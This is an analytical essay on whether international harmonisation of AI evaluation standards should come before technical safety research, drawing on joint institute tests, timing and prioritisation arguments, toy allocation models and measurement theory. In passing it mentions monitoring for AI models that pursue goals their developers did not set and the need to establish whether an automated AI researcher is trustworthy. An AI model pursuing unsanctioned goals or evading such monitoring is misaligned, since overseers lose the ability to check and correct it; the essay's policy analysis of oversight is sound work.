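# Whether harmonising AI measurement standards should take priority over technical safety research in the near term

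## The claim and the background it needs

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI systems to find out what the systems can do and how much harm they might cause, but they have no single method for doing so. An institute in London and one in Washington may give the same system different instructions and different amounts of computing time, so that nobody can reliably compare their published results. Since 2024, officials, companies and researchers have asked for a method that every country would accept. A stronger position is that agreeing on this method should take priority over further research on making the systems safe, at least in the near term.

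### One model, three scores

An early joint test by three governments gives a small, well-documented example of the problem. In October and November 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that its maker, Meta, lets anyone download. The results appear in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). One of the question sets, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and mixes in questions that the text cannot answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American team reported a score of 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. (The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gives.)

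All three teams asked the same model the same questions. But the Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporeans added four worked examples while the British added none.

These were scores on a reading test, and nobody drew a conclusion about danger from them. But if the test had measured hacking skill, and both countries had required extra safeguards for models scoring 80 or higher, the same scores would have led the American institute to rule the model dangerous and the British institute to clear it.

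On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Singapore first reported 89.9 per cent correct, against 94.8 for the United Kingdom and 96.4 for the United States. The teams shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to two settings: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how much text the model could produce while reasoning. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2. Some disagreements between countries are therefore errors that teams can fix by comparing notes. Comparing notes could not settle the reading test, because no team had made a mistake there. The teams had made different choices about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and somebody would have to decide which choice should count.

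Governments still publish figures that look more comparable than they are. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American safety institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found that the same model matched leading closed models released four to seven months before it. Both may well be right, because the American figure summarises a broad suite of tests and the British one covers only cyber skills. But a minister comparing the two figures cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the skills tested and how much from the testing method.

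Chinese testers use yet another scale. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk, where red means that development or deployment should stop. It placed no recent model in the red zone. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1, one of its main findings was how far the model trailed the best American ones. There is no agreed way to convert between the Shanghai result, which bears on whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the American result, which bears on who is ahead.

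### The terms

A measurement standard is an agreed way to measure a property of an AI system and report the result, so that people can compare results from different places. It is a type of technical standard, which Roberts and Ziosi define in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, quoting two large standards bodies, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. One existing example is ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, which includes statistical metrics for bias in AI systems. Others are still being developed. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, runs a consortium that is preparing preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", on how to test whether an AI system meets its requirements. These are intended for the private-sector process that turns drafts into standards.

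Harmonisation means making the measurement standards of different countries or bodies the same, or close enough that each accepts the other's results. The European standards that will support the EU's AI Act are one example, since many derive from international texts. Joint testing is another. The AI Security Institute describes an exercise in which several national institutes tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in multiple languages. In English, the agents' safeguards passed only about 40 per cent of the tests.

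Technical safety research is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to understand and oversee them. It includes interpretability, which traces how the computations inside a model produce its answers, and work on monitoring, which looks for reliable ways to notice that a model is pursuing something its developers did not ask for. It can overlap with measurement, since a researcher who builds a test for deception in models is arguably doing both.

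A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), brings together experts from many countries to write technical documents by consensus. Companies may adopt these documents voluntarily, and governments may write them into law. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models, studies their risks and advises on how to reduce them.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that the established bodies should keep to well-understood problems and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer, more agile partners. Their case study was fairness in language models, where countries disagree about values as well as methods. Countries might agree more easily on a test of hacking skill, though it would probably go out of date sooner.

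### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls for better AI testing across borders may be making any of three claims:

- AI needs better measurement, because present tests often fail to show how a system will behave in use.
- Countries need the same measurement, because otherwise they cannot compare risks or trust each other's results.
- Reaching that sameness should come before technical safety research when money, skilled people and political attention run short.

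Only the last of these, the priority claim, is in dispute here. The other two matter as possible support for it.

A measurement can easily be harmonised without being good. After the three institutes fixed their software, their GSM8K results were within two points of each other. But the institutes acknowledged that the test was probably saturated, meaning that good models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. They had harmonised a measurement that was little use for learning about the model. A test can also be excellent without being harmonised, for example if one country builds it and keeps it classified.

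The priority claim also does not follow from the other two. Even if AI tests are poor and differ from country to country, the next research grant may still do more good if it funds work on controlling AI systems. The priority claim is a comparison, so it needs evidence about what safety research would achieve as well as evidence that measurement is poor.

### Who asks for what

The main intergovernmental forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members chose four areas for joint work,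 which they did not rank: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common testing practices, sharing approaches to interpreting tests, and bringing in countries at all levels of development.

The Network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator.

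The members have so far agreed on fairly general principles. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they hold that evaluators should state what a test is for, document their methods so that others can repeat them, give estimates of uncertainty and consider more than one language. Participants had not settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or which measures should come first when resources are limited, and they could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. The Network has since completed a first guidance document on best practice. One aim of the document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is to make evaluations easier to compare.

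China is not a member. Members can still measure Chinese models, since anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it, as CAISI did. But they lack China's acceptance of the results, which full harmonisation requires.

A broader case for better testing comes from *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD, so it does not amount to a call by the organisation. The "gap" is the distance between how AI systems do in tests and how they do in the world. The roadmap proposes to:

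1. balance standardisation against the needs of different languages, cultures and uses;
2. test systems throughout their life, in the laboratory and after release;
3. train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to the people affected;
4. fit tests to each company's role, since a firm that builds a model and a firm that deploys it face different questions;
5. develop the tests through an efficient process with contributions from industry, government, academia and civil society.

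Only the first step is directly about uniformity, and it recommends uniformity only within limits. The article does argue that similar tests across regions would cut companies' costs and make it easier for new firms to enter the market. This argument is about trade and would hold even if AI posed no serious danger.

The most prominent proposal for common standards is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, two days before the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the UN Security Council. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Standard-setting would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on existing safety institutes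 in other countries.

*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas the standards could cover. First, developers and governments would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and track how much research inside a company already runs without people. Second, they would agree which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. Third, they would classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. OpenAI said explicitly that the standards would not amount to licensing or compulsory review before release, and that each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. It compared the arrangement to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep national authority.

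The company's reason for wanting sameness is close to the lesson of the 2024 pilot. Differences in tests, reporting rules and definitions of an incident make it harder for countries to compare risks, in the summary of NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. There is a difficulty in the choice of leader, however. CAISI's official tasks include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" and advancing American leadership in AI, and a Chinese laboratory might reasonably hesitate to accept a yardstick from that source. (OpenAI has since suggested a particular quantity, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as one common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).)

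Companies had already complained about the lack of a common method. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, submitted models to the British institute while objecting that its tests did not match CAISI's. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the largest AI companies were working on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

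### Does anyone hold the priority claim?

All of these bodies want better or more uniform measurement, and several treat it as urgent, but none of them, including the Network, the OECD and OpenAI, ranks it above technical safety research. Others may defend the claim that it should take priority.

The texts on OpenAI point the other way, or at least to both activities together. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI holds that faster progress in AI requires a matching increase in alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with making systems act on human intentions and values. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised continued work on alignment and monitoring and added that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough". On that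 view, shared standards are a necessary addition to research. Lehane wrote that industry standards should start most urgently with monitoring models for misbehaviour, which depends on safety research at least as much as on measurement.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staff member, comes closer to saying that a standard must come first. By then the US government was restricting the release of new models without having said what developers must do to gain approval. The commentary argues that officials will refuse every request to release a model until some safety standard exists. This is a strong argument for urgency, but it compares a standard with arbitrary licensing, not with research. The standard it asks for would also have to specify what makes a model safe enough, which goes beyond measurement.

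Institutions may also show a preference through what they do. Research was one of the Network's four original areas, but the Network now describes its focus as the science of measurement and evaluation. NIST's consortium has also dropped "safety" from its name and will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. These shifts of attention are real, but they are weak evidence that anyone has judged safety research less valuable. The British institute, which coordinates the Network, still lists developing and testing ways to reduce risk among its tasks. A forum of ten governments may turn to measurement simply because governments have to do that part of the work together.

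## What it means to give one activity priority

In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that international coordination on AI "needs to become a top priority for governments around the world". A government could agree and still not know what to do, because giving coordination priority can mean several things. The government could open talks this month without changing anything else, give the talks a bigger budget than research, assign them its next spare official, or stop funding research until the talks succeed. A good argument for one of these can be a poor argument for another.

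### Four meanings of the word

The claim that harmonisation should take priority over technical safety research can mean:

- first in time: work on harmonisation starts earlier;
- more of the total: harmonisation receives the larger share of money and people over the whole period;
- priority at the margin: the next unit of effort does more good in harmonisation, whatever each activity should receive in total;
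- strict precedence: research receives nothing until harmonisation is complete.

To see how these come apart, imagine four governments that each have £10 million and one year to spend on the two activities.

| What the government does | How harmonisation has priority |
|---|---|
| Opens talks in January and starts research in March, with the talks still running. Spends £2 million on the talks, which have all the staff they can use, and £8 million on research. | First in time only |
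| Starts both in January. Spends £7 million on harmonisation, because it must equip test laboratories in several countries. The laboratories are now fully staffed, so another pound would do more good in research. | More of the total only |
| Starts both in January. Spends £9 million on research and £1 million on talks, which stall because nobody has hired the engineers to compare test results. | At the margin only |
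| Freezes research until countries sign a common test. They sign in February, at a cost of £1 million that no extra money could have sped up, and research gets the other £9 million. | Strict precedence, and so also first in time |

Strict precedence is the only meaning of priority that implies another, because an activity that must finish before the other begins must also start first. An activity can start first without strict precedence, as when the government opened its talks in January but did not make research wait for them to end.

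Recent proposals use several of these meanings. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. He proposes a new international standards body as the realistic near-term option, which is a claim about what can come first in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The slowdown would come first, but much of its value would lie in the research it made time for. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues were concerned with the share of total spending when they asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and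 the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests a rule of strict precedence. Companies would not cross a common limit on development until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This rule would put both safety research and measurement ahead of building stronger models, because companies need research to reach the milestone and an agreed measure to know where the limit lies.

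Which activity should come first also depends on who is doing the work. A 2024 forum post, *Safety concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance*, argues that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money) put too much into alignment research and too little into governance and advocacy. One of its reasons is that only the leading companies have the newest models, so outsiders can contribute less to alignment. That may be a good reason for an outsider to choose governance, but it doesn't apply to a researcher inside one of those companies. Governments have a reason to work on harmonisation, because only they can commit a country to accepting another country's test results.

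### When early work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which later. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential.) He thought it plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could have ten times the value.

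His reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to deal with it, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then learn that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

Both safety research and measurement standards can become outdated as AI advances. A method for controlling today's models may not work on their successors. Tests can become outdated just as quickly, and OpenAI notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Countries that had spent those years negotiating a common version of such a benchmark would have gained little from it. Allan Dafoe, in an essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, predicted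 that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail".

But Ord was writing in 2014, when surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Officials today can run the systems that worry them and study how those systems fail. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to delay either research or harmonisation than it was then. It still counts against standards that specify exact questions and pass marks, since these depend most on the characteristics of this year's models.

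Ord also gives reasons for acting early. One is course-setting, because a group heading in the wrong direction gains more by turning sooner. A common measure could help with this. If countries could see that models were becoming harder to monitor faster than they were becoming more useful, they could move money and people accordingly. This helps only if somebody acts on the result and the result is right, because a misleading measure would send every country in the same wrong direction. Research can also set a course, and Ord allows for some early specialist work to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter.

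He makes a similar case for work that increases later capacity, such as training people or building organisations. Harmonisation includes some work of this kind. Agreeing on a particular hacking test is specific work that may soon be out of date, but training testers in ten countries, and getting them used to sharing code and logs, builds capacity that remains useful when the test changes. In his essay, Dafoe roughly estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies in assets of this kind (expertise, networks, credibility) and the rest in the particular answers it produces. His estimate is about governance research, but the same may well be true of talks between measurement institutes.

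Ord's last reason is serial depth, meaning that some work consists of stages that must happen in order, so starting sooner helps more than adding workers. A standard has to pass through drafting, comment, approval and adoption, and doubling the number of delegates will not halve the time. Safety research also has stages, since researchers must find a way to monitor a model before they can test that method at scale. Ord was least sure of this factor and did not know how many years of head start it justified.

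Serial depth, the number of stages that must happen in sequence, is a reason to start harmonisation early but not to spend more on it. If money cannot speed up a stage, a small team is enough to keep it moving. And if the first stage of developing a good standard is finding out what to measure, serial depth is also a reason to start research first.

AI may change the balance by doing some of the work itself. OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among its main goals. If such systems soon speed up research while diplomatic negotiations remain as slow as they are now, people might do better to spend their own time on agreements now and leave more of the research for later. But in the perplexity article, Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to let companies use the full possible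 speed-up in building models. Before relying on the automated researcher's safety work, people would also have to establish that it was trustworthy, which is itself a research problem.

### An uncertain deadline

Ord's scheme leaves much of the direct work until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows how long that work can wait. If dangerous AI arrives early, only the people working now will have had a chance to prepare for it. If it arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem, so an hour of work today will be a smaller share of the total.

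He makes this precise with a model of diminishing returns. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort they put in. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. So one extra unit of effort raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

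Cotton-Barratt then compares work aimed at AI that arrives soon (S, within 20 years of 2015) with work aimed at AI that arrives later (L, in the five decades after that):

value of S ÷ value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort each would receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that case much less likely. In a second model, where work today attracts more work tomorrow, work on the later case was about 50% more valuable. He expected the true answer to be between the two and warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could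 reverse the result.

The comparison is between two dates, so it gives a reason to favour work that can produce results before an early deadline, whether that work is research or harmonisation. A monitoring method that one company can install next month would qualify, and an agreement between two or three institutes to use the same settings might, but a standard that needs five years of negotiation would not.

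Gan's formal model also supports early research, but for a different reason. Safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so Gan finds that a laboratory that diverts computing power from serving customers to extra safety work should concentrate that work near the start. A measurement standard would benefit from an early start in the same way only if it began to reduce risk once countries adopted it. A standard that only records how dangerous models are does not reduce risk until a rule or decision uses it.

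In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of AI arrival dates. He wants governments to do more to guard against an early arrival. He also defends slow projects, such as founding a field of research, which achieve less than quicker ones over three years but can achieve more over ten or longer. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. If so, the safest early work on harmonisation is work that is useful straight away, such as common reporting of test settings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts both evaluation standards and safety research among investments that make sense across many forecasts, and considers both especially valuable when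 countries coordinate them. It adds that many such preparations may not mature in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Timing says when to work on something. To judge where the next unit of effort should go, many funders and charities ask how large a problem is, how easily people can make progress on it (its tractability) and how few resources it already has (its neglectedness). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing a career, turns these into three quantities that can be multiplied:

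- scale: the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem;
- tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: the percentage of the problem solved for a given percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or pound represents.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or pound. This is priority at the margin, in a form that someone could try to calculate.

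Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people work on safety research and 50 on harmonisation, and that doubling each workforce would solve 10 per cent of the research problem and 5 per cent of the harmonisation problem. Adding one person to research would increase its workforce by 0.1 per cent and solve about 0.01 per cent of its problem. Adding that person to harmonisation instead would increase its workforce by 2 per cent and solve about 0.1 per cent of its problem. Harmonisation is then the better choice unless solving the research problem would be worth more than ten times as much as solving the harmonisation problem, which it might be. Even a tenfold overall advantage would be a close call by the standards of 80,000 Hours, which scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten and treats a gap of three points or fewer as close.

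The figures also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria may score better than global health. Comparing a shared test of hacking skill with the whole of safety research would be unfair for the same reason. Neglectedness is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Few people may be working on harmonisation because governments have overlooked it, or because nobody yet has a measure worth agreeing on.

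*Against neglectedness*, a forum post, raises another difficulty with the method. Some problems yield most of their value only when completely solved, so the average value of a percentage point of progress is a poor guide to the value of the next one. Harmonisation may be partly like this. If nine of the ten leading developers accept a common test and the tenth does not, companies have an excuse to ignore it. But two countries that share a test can compare their results, so some of the value comes before everyone adopts the test.

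80,000 Hours suggests that a large group should work out the ideal division of its people and then which way to move from its current one, whereas an individual looks for the best place to put one career.

### A toy model

A small invented model shows how the ideal division and the next move can point in different directions. Ten units of effort are available, x for research and y for harmonisation. Research produces a safeguard that works with probability x/(x+6). Harmonisation gives countries a shared way to check the safeguard, and they all adopt it with probability y/(y+2). Success needs both, so the chance of success is:

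x/(x+6) × y/(y+2), with x + y = 10

The 6 and the 2 are the amounts of effort needed for each chance to reach one half, so research is harder in this model.

| Research | Harmonisation | Safeguard works | Adopted everywhere | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
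| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The best split is 6 units for research and 4 for harmonisation, with a one in three chance of success. At that point a little more effort raises either probability by the same proportion. (The proportional gain is 6/(x(x+6)) for research and 2/(y(y+2)) for harmonisation, and both equal 1/12 there.)

Suppose that a government starts with 9 units in research and 1 in harmonisation. Moving one unit to harmonisation raises its chance of success from 0.20 to about 0.29, so harmonisation has priority at the margin, although research should get more in total. A government that starts with 3 units in research and 7 in harmonisation should do the reverse, since moving one unit to research raises its chance from 0.26 to 0.30. Strict precedence does badly if the money runs out before the favoured activity is complete, because ten units in one activity and none in the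 other give no chance of success. Any split from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3 does almost as well as the best one.

Research gets more in total only because it is harder in this model. If the 6 and the 2 were swapped, the best split would be 4 for research and 6 for harmonisation.

The model also assumes that each activity is useless without the other. Dafoe describes managing competition and making AI safe as sometimes complements and sometimes substitutes, since progress on one can lower the burden on the other. If either a working safeguard or a universal agreement were enough, the best split would be 3 for research and 7 for harmonisation, because agreement is easier to get. The truth may lie between these two cases. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause AI development for 36 months and verify that both comply. In that model, the pause is useful on its own, and if the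 follower also matches the leader's safety research, the probability of global catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

The toy model has so far taken for granted that the common measure is a good one. Suppose instead that harmonisation counts only in proportion to the measure's validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, and that validity depends on research and also equals x/(x+6). The chance of success becomes:

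x/(x+6) × x/(x+6) × y/(y+2)

Research now both builds the safeguard and improves the test that countries use to check it. The best split moves to 7 units for research and 3 for harmonisation, and the chance of success falls to about 0.17. A government at 6 and 4, previously the best split, should now put its next unit into research. But a government at 9 and 1 should still move a unit to harmonisation, which would raise its chance from 0.12 to 0.16. Even when a measure's validity depends on research, a government can have too few people working on agreement.

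The size of the shift depends on how a poor measure does harm. In the version above, low validity reduces the benefit of whatever countries agree. If low validity instead wasted some of the effort of reaching agreement, so that each unit of harmonisation counted as only x/(x+6) of a unit, the best split would stay at 6 and 4, with a 0.25 chance of success. Research would make each unit of harmonisation more effective, but there would be fewer effective units, so each additional one would be worth more. These two effects cancel at the best split.

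A measure might also become valid all at once. Suppose nobody has a usable measure until research has received 5 units, and the measure is fully valid from then on. The best division of the ten units is still 6 for research and 4 for harmonisation, but the order now matters. Any harmonisation before the fifth unit of research is wasted, so research has strict precedence until then. After that, 4 of the remaining 5 units should go to harmonisation.

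## What a common measure of AI would consist of

A common measure of AI needs several separate agreements. Countries could agree on a definition of hacking skill but test for it differently, or use the same test but disagree about which score is too high. The measurement must also be worth agreeing on, so this section first describes what makes a measurement good.

### The parts of a measurement

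Suppose several countries want to restrict AI models with dangerous hacking skill. The property being measured is that skill, which testers can't observe directly. They set tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and infer the skill from the results. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI has many properties that must be inferred, and that, unlike length, they overlap or lack a clear definition. General capability is especially hard to define. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, neither is more capable overall until somebody decides how much each subject counts.

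A small mistake can invalidate a test. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test drawn from real software projects, contained a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden check expected two. A model that followed the instructions failed, so the task did not measure its programming ability. OpenAI reviewed the whole test and judged roughly 30 per cent of the tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

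Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. OpenAI had five software developers and a set of AI agents judge the same suspicious tasks, and a researcher then checked the agents' findings. The two reviews agreed in only 74 per cent of cases, so a task's verdict depended partly on who reviewed it. A test can be reliable without being valid, as with the check for two spaces, which would reject the correct answer every time.

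Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that the measured property could plausibly have, given the result. METR, an evaluation group, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the programming tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

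Elicitation accounted for the gap between the three institutes' reading scores in 2024, and it can also have a large effect on programming scores. The research group Epoch AI ran models on another programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and changed only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that scores differed by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

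Comparability means that people can set results from different places side by side and learn something about the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that one model's score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the settings. The choice of hosting company made an even bigger difference. GLM-4.6, which many companies host, scored around 80 per cent through some of them and below 40 per cent through others, because of faults such as cut-off answers. Two institutes could therefore use the same questions and settings and still get different results because they used different hosting companies.

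### Order, equal steps and a true zero

Scores also differ in which calculations are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, as with first, second and third place in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre one.

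The type of scale limits the rules that countries can sensibly write. A scale that only ranks models is enough for a rule that restricts every model at least as capable as a named reference model. A rule that lets companies advance by a fixed number of points each year needs a scale with equal steps, or it will be strict at one level and lax at another. A rule that requires a model to be half as capable as its predecessor needs a scale with a true zero.

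Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has even equal intervals. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not necessarily 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who scores four. One reason, according to the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is that a designer may have included many tasks of similar difficulty, so that a ten-point gain on those tasks reflects less progress than a ten-point gain elsewhere on the test.

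Time horizons look more promising because minutes have a true zero, but equal increases in minutes may not be equal increases in capability. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, this one routine update, which added 426 minutes, would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, which Lewis finds implausible. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the horizon would be closer to a scale of ability.

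He accepts that this is partly a matter of interpretation. Even with his objection, the minutes are still a ratio scale of task length, which a government could use if it wanted to regulate task length. Lewis makes the same objection to log-perplexity, a form of the measure that OpenAI suggested. It has natural units, but they need not be equal steps of ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

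The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put general capability on an interval scale. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single one can compare a model from 2023 with a model from 2026. The ECI links 41 benchmarks by using the results of models tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one to show how much harder the newer one is.

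*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its usual form, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

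The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If the slope a is 1, a model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 per cent, a model two units above it 88 per cent and a model one unit below it 27 per cent. Two models that score 88 and 27 per cent are therefore about three units apart. Epoch AI uses a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the models and benchmarks at once, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

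On this scale, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026, with a score of 162.5.

If two institutes' procedures give results 4 points apart for the same model, the gap equals over three months of progress at the frontier, based on the trend of 14 points a year.

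A gap of this size could change how a government sees a rival. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model that American and British testers placed at different distances behind the frontier, has an ECI of 149.2. The frontier trend reached that level in mid-July 2025, about nine months before the model's release. If an institute used a better scaffold and got 153.2, which the trend reached in late October 2025, it would report a lag of six months for the same model, and neither figure would be a mistake.

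Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. He sees no good reason why tests of chess, science and programming should all behave that way. The order of the models is much more robust. Replacing each score with the model's rank barely changes the overall picture (the correlation is about 0.97). Converting points into months also avoids some of the difficulty, because it relies on when the frontier reached a level, not on how much ability a point represents.

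Another problem for a legal standard is that old scores change. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In earlier figures, which end with models from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. A law with a limit of 153.5 would have restricted Gemini 3 Pro on the first set of figures but not on the second. Countries could freeze one version of the index, but it would then lack the harder benchmarks needed to measure newer models.

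### Five things to harmonise

Countries that wanted to use such an index together could harmonise any of five things:

- vocabulary: what terms such as "refusal", "agent" and "incident" mean;
- test procedure: the tasks, instructions, tools, computing time and scoring rules;
- metric: the calculation that turns the test results into a reported number;
- threshold: the number at which a rule takes effect;
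- mutual acceptance of results: each country's willingness to rely on a test that another has run.

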